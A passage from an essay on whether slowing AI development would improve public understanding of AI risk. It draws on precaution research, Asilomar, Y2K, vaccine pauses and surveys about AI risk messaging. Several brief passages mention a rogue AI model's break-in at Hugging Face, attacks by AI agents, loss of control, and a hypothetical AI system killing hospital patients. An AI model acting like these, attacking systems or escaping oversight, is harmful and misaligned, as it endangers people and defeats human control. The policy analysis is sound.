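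People who hear the open letter's reason for a slowdown learn that many insiders fear losing control of AI. Altman's reason implies disruption, but not necessarily catastrophe. If governments slowed AI development to save electricity, the public might learn nothing about AI's dangers.

Experiments on mobile phone radiation suggest that people treat official precautions as a sign of danger. In *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception* (2005), Wiedemann and Schütz gave 246 Austrians, mostly students and university employees, a text saying that existing limits on exposure were adequate. Some versions added a precaution, such as Switzerland's decision to make its limits ten times stricter in some places. People who read about a precaution felt more threatened by the radiation than those who did not. Adding a sentence about scientific uncertainty, the actual reason for the precautions,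 made no difference.

In a second experiment, Wiedemann and Schütz told some of the 84 participants that local authorities wanted residents to help decide where to put phone masts. These participants had less trust that the authorities were protecting public health, but did not feel significantly more threatened.

Later research on precautionary messages is mixed. *Does precautionary information about electromagnetic fields trigger nocebo responses?* notes that most studies found higher perceived risk after such messages, but that in one experiment, brochures with only technical information also raised perceived risk. In *RF‐EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities*, Eggeling‐Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues (2026) tested 2,169 people in Germany and Greece. Simple tips for reducing exposure from one's own phone mostly left perceived risk and trust unchanged, but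 adding an explanation of what "precaution" means raised perceived risk.

A slowdown is more like the stricter Swiss limits than like tips for phone users, so it would probably make some people more concerned about AI. But scientists have not established any health risk from phone signals within the legal limits, so the Austrian participants became more afraid of something that is probably harmless. People can infer danger from a precaution without understanding the danger, and even when there isn't one. If a government slowed AI development without giving a good reason, people might worry more but understand very little about the risks.

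### Slowing down before or after an incident

Biologists once paused a line of research before anything had gone wrong. By the early 1970s they could combine DNA from different organisms, and some feared the resulting organisms might escape and cause disease. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes an open letter of July 1974 that asked scientists to stop such research until an international conference could assess the hazards. Many scientists protested, but all complied.

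The conference met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Another National Library of Medicine account credits it with bringing the risks to public attention, after which Berkeley, San Diego and Cambridge, Massachusetts, sought to regulate the research. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God's Law’* describes Cambridge residents crowding into City Hall for a hearing in June 1976. The council then imposed its own three-month moratorium, extended it by three months, and set up a citizens' review board.

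The board had seven members, including a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company and a nun who worked as a nurse, and none of them had done biology research. Cambridge Day reports that they met twice a week for four months and heard both sides, like a jury. They agreed that the research should go ahead if scientists followed safety guidelines, which the council made law in 1977.

This is the best counterexample to the skeptical argument, since a pause without an accident led to a public debate and to careful study by ordinary people. But almost two years passed between the scientists' letter and the hearing. Cambridge is also home to Harvard and MIT, so the research was a local issue there in a way it wasn't for most Americans. And once the board members understood the subject, they chose to let the work continue. People who want a slowdown to improve public understanding of AI should accept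 that a better-informed public might want development to resume.

In 2017, South Korea's government paused construction of two nuclear reactors and asked a panel of citizens whether to resume. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation (2026)* describes how organizers surveyed the panel before it received any information, after it studied the arguments, and again after a three-day meeting. The panel recommended finishing the reactors.

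American regulators paused the Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine for ten days in April 2021 after reports of rare blood clots. *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)* (Salmon, Schuh and colleagues, 2022) found that 66% of people in an online survey had heard about the pause. Of those, 44% named blood clots as the reason without prompting, or about 29% of everyone surveyed. Most people did not name the reason unprompted, even though the pause came during a pandemic, followed specific incidents and had a simple explanation.

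Among unvaccinated Americans, reluctance to get vaccinated grew by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause and 0.4 points a day during it, then levelled off. Part of the growth probably came from willing people getting vaccinated, which left a more reluctant group behind. *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* found no significant difference in overall vaccination between countries that paused the AstraZeneca vaccine in March 2021 and those that did not, though people moved away from that vaccine.

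When a pause follows an incident, leaders can point to what happened, but people may learn only about the product involved. After a serious accident at one AI company, the public might decide that the company was careless and its rivals were safe. Leaders can explain the general danger if they pause before an incident, but they have to persuade people who have seen no harm. Supporters of a slowdown now could cite the July break-in, even if nothing worse had happened.

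### Complacency and the year-2000 bug

Successful prevention can make a danger look exaggerated, which is often called the prevention paradox. The standard example is the year-2000 bug. Many computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might have confused 2000 with 1900. The research company Gartner estimated that dealing with the problem would cost $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide, and the US Commerce Department put the American share at about $100 billion.

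The share of Americans who told Gallup they expected major Y2K problems fell from about a third in late 1998 to less than a tenth a year later. Programmers were working on the repairs during that time, so much of the decline may have been a reasonable response to good news. Little went wrong on January 1, 2000. One of the more serious failures interrupted the processing of images from American spy satellites.

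Experts still disagree about whether the money was well spent. A US Senate committee concluded that the repairs had averted a crisis. The economist John Quiggin later argued that much of the work was unnecessary, because countries and small businesses that had done far less also had few problems. Defenders of the repairs reply that these countries and businesses often relied less on old computer systems, and that they benefited from fixes that software companies had made for all their customers.

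Bayes' rule shows how the paradox arises. Suppose someone was 50% sure that the bug was dangerous, and that good repairs gave even a dangerous bug a 90% chance of passing without incident. A harmless bug was certain to pass without incident, so the absence of incidents should lower their estimate only to 47%. A person who forgets about the repairs might think that a dangerous bug had just a 10% chance of passing without incident, and their estimate would fall to 9%.

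Quiggin's comparison is the right kind of evidence, because if a country made few Y2K repairs and still had few problems in January 2000, that is a reason to doubt the danger. A worldwide AI slowdown would leave no such country for comparison. If only some countries slowed down, people could learn from what happened in the others, but the danger would continue in those countries.

As with nuclear reactors, how reassuring a quiet period should be depends on exposure, which for AI means how much people use the systems in question. Suppose someone expects one serious incident a year, with as much confidence as if they had seen two incidents in two years of normal use. With the formula for accident rates, a further quiet year of normal use should lower their estimate to

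$$\frac{2}{2+1} \approx 0.67 \text{ incidents a year.}$$

If governments had cut the use of AI by 90%, that year would count as only a tenth of a year, and the estimate should fall only to 2/2.1, or 0.95. The quiet year is no evidence about the safety of more powerful models that nobody has trained, because exposure to them is zero.

Complacency would also be more dangerous with AI than it was with the year-2000 bug. Once programmers had dealt with the date change, it hardly mattered if people thought the warnings had been silly. A slowdown of AI development might end with the main danger still ahead and voters losing patience with the restrictions. Researchers could reduce this problem by testing existing models under controlled conditions and publishing the failures, which would give people new evidence without waiting for an accident.

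### What can information do without an incident?

A public event at Harvard University in March 2026 seemed to change minds about AI in about an hour. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports survey results from before and after a short talk by Nate Soares, a long discussion in which Greg Kestin raised objections, and audience questions. Soares co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Attendees estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%.

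The average answer rose by about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The increase looks larger in the medians because people chose from seven ranges, and the median moved from the 40–60% range to the next one up. Of the 89 people who could be matched across both surveys, 29 gave a higher answer afterwards, 6 gave a lower one and 54 gave the same one.

People who knew little about the subject moved most, by 12 points on average, as one would expect if they were learning. None of the ten self-described experts raised their answer, and two lowered theirs. But the audience had chosen to come to a talk about extinction, and only about half of the roughly 180 people there completed both surveys. Some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who co-wrote the study. Kestin and Soares took the second measurement at the event and did not follow people up, so their results can't show whether the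 change lasted.

The survey also did not test whether people understood the arguments better. They became more confident in their estimates, but a persuasive speaker can have that effect without improving people's understanding.

Short messages shown to less self-selected audiences have smaller effects. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. In two of the experiments, these headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.25 to 0.28 points on a five-point scale. A ten-point version of the question gave weaker results. Participants still thought immediate harms such as misinformation and job losses were more likely than a catastrophe. Hoes and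 Gilardi found no consistent sign that the headlines made people care less about these harms.

The tone of a message can also affect worry and policy support differently. In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, frightening messages about AI raised perceived risk the most, while hopeful ones raised support for regulation more, partly because they made people think regulation would work. A campaign that measured only worry would choose the wrong message for changing policy.

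A little evidence suggests that the effects of information about AI can last for days. The online workers in the 2023 experiment also sorted expert comments, either about AI or about fashion. Four to seven days later, in what looked like an unrelated survey, those who had read mostly positive comments about AI were slightly more willing to let governments use it. The workers had to judge each comment and explain which was most persuasive, so they probably paid more attention than someone scrolling past a headline. A week is also much shorter than a slowdown that might last years.

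Deliberative polls are a better test of understanding because they give people time and opposing arguments. *DeliberationBench (2026)* explains the method, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed. Organizers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced material, let them talk in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. Participants often change their views substantially and know measurably more afterwards. On complicated policy questions, deliberation can also bring political opponents' views closer together.

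Most of that research is on subjects other than AI. Belgium convened a panel of 60 randomly selected citizens to discuss AI in 2024, but the panel mainly produced recommendations. These show what the participants wanted after studying AI, not how far their beliefs had changed. Citizens' panels also inform only the people who take part, unless the media cover what they learned. A slowdown would allow time for many such panels, but someone would have to organize them.

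### Should anyone hope for a warning shot?

Some people in AI safety expect a warning shot to make strong policy possible. They often cite *Sputnik*, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. Americans already knew about Soviet advances in weapons, but the satellite made those advances seem threatening. Within a year Congress had passed a large education program, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled. *Sputnik* is an odd model for people who want a slowdown, though, because the United States responded by speeding up. A frightening demonstration of AI could just as easily convince a government that it must build more powerful systems before its rivals do.

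Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks a disaster would work as a warning only for people who already know what it would mean, recognize it quickly and know what to do next. She imagines an AI system that kills several thousand patients in intensive care. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update, and by the time investigators find the real cause, most people have moved on. She therefore thinks campaigners should spend the time before any disaster explaining the danger. If she is right, they could use a slowdown without incidents to prepare people for a later disaster.

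The July break-in partly supports Elmore. Most people in the August focus groups had not heard of it, and those who knew about it could disagree about the remedy. The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's own chief executive wanted companies to disclose attacks by AI agents but did not back a bill that would let the government restrict or shut down a model during a loss of control.

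Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares also works, is more pessimistic. He argues that good policy requires people to understand many things about AI, and a disaster might correct only how afraid they are. Frightened governments could then pass bad rules that are hard to change, or slow the most careful developers more than the reckless ones. Some years before the break-in, he guessed that a warning shot had an 85% chance of making no major difference, a 12% chance of making things much worse and a 3% chance of making them much better. He stressed that these numbers were unreliable. They also applied to events at least a tenth as deadly as the September 11 attacks, so the break-in does not test his forecast.

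Others think people can understand the risk without a disaster. They point out that governments understood the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had exploded one, and that politicians have a personal reason to care about a technology that could kill them too. The nuclear example is better evidence that understanding can come without a disaster than that good policy will follow, since the United States and the Soviet Union went on to build tens of thousands of warheads.

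A "risk awareness moment" is a point after which the relevant people are so concerned about extreme risks from AI that drastic measures become possible, though not inevitable. It could follow an accident, but it could also come without a disaster, after a book or years of gradual persuasion. Officials could reach it before the public does. The concept is useful for planning because a law may need only a few hundred convinced legislators. It is harder to test, since nobody can be sure that the moment has arrived until someone tries to pass a drastic measure.

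Elmore also objects on moral grounds to hoping for a warning shot, because the purpose of AI safety is to prevent disasters. Some of her readers replied that campaigners can prepare for moments of unusual public attention, such as by drafting laws in advance, without wanting anyone to get hurt. That seems right, but hoping for a warning shot still makes sense only if the disaster is small, people understand it correctly and governments respond well, and nobody can ensure all of that. On Bensinger's rough figures, a warning shot would be four times as likely to make matters much worse as to make them much better, even before counting the victims.
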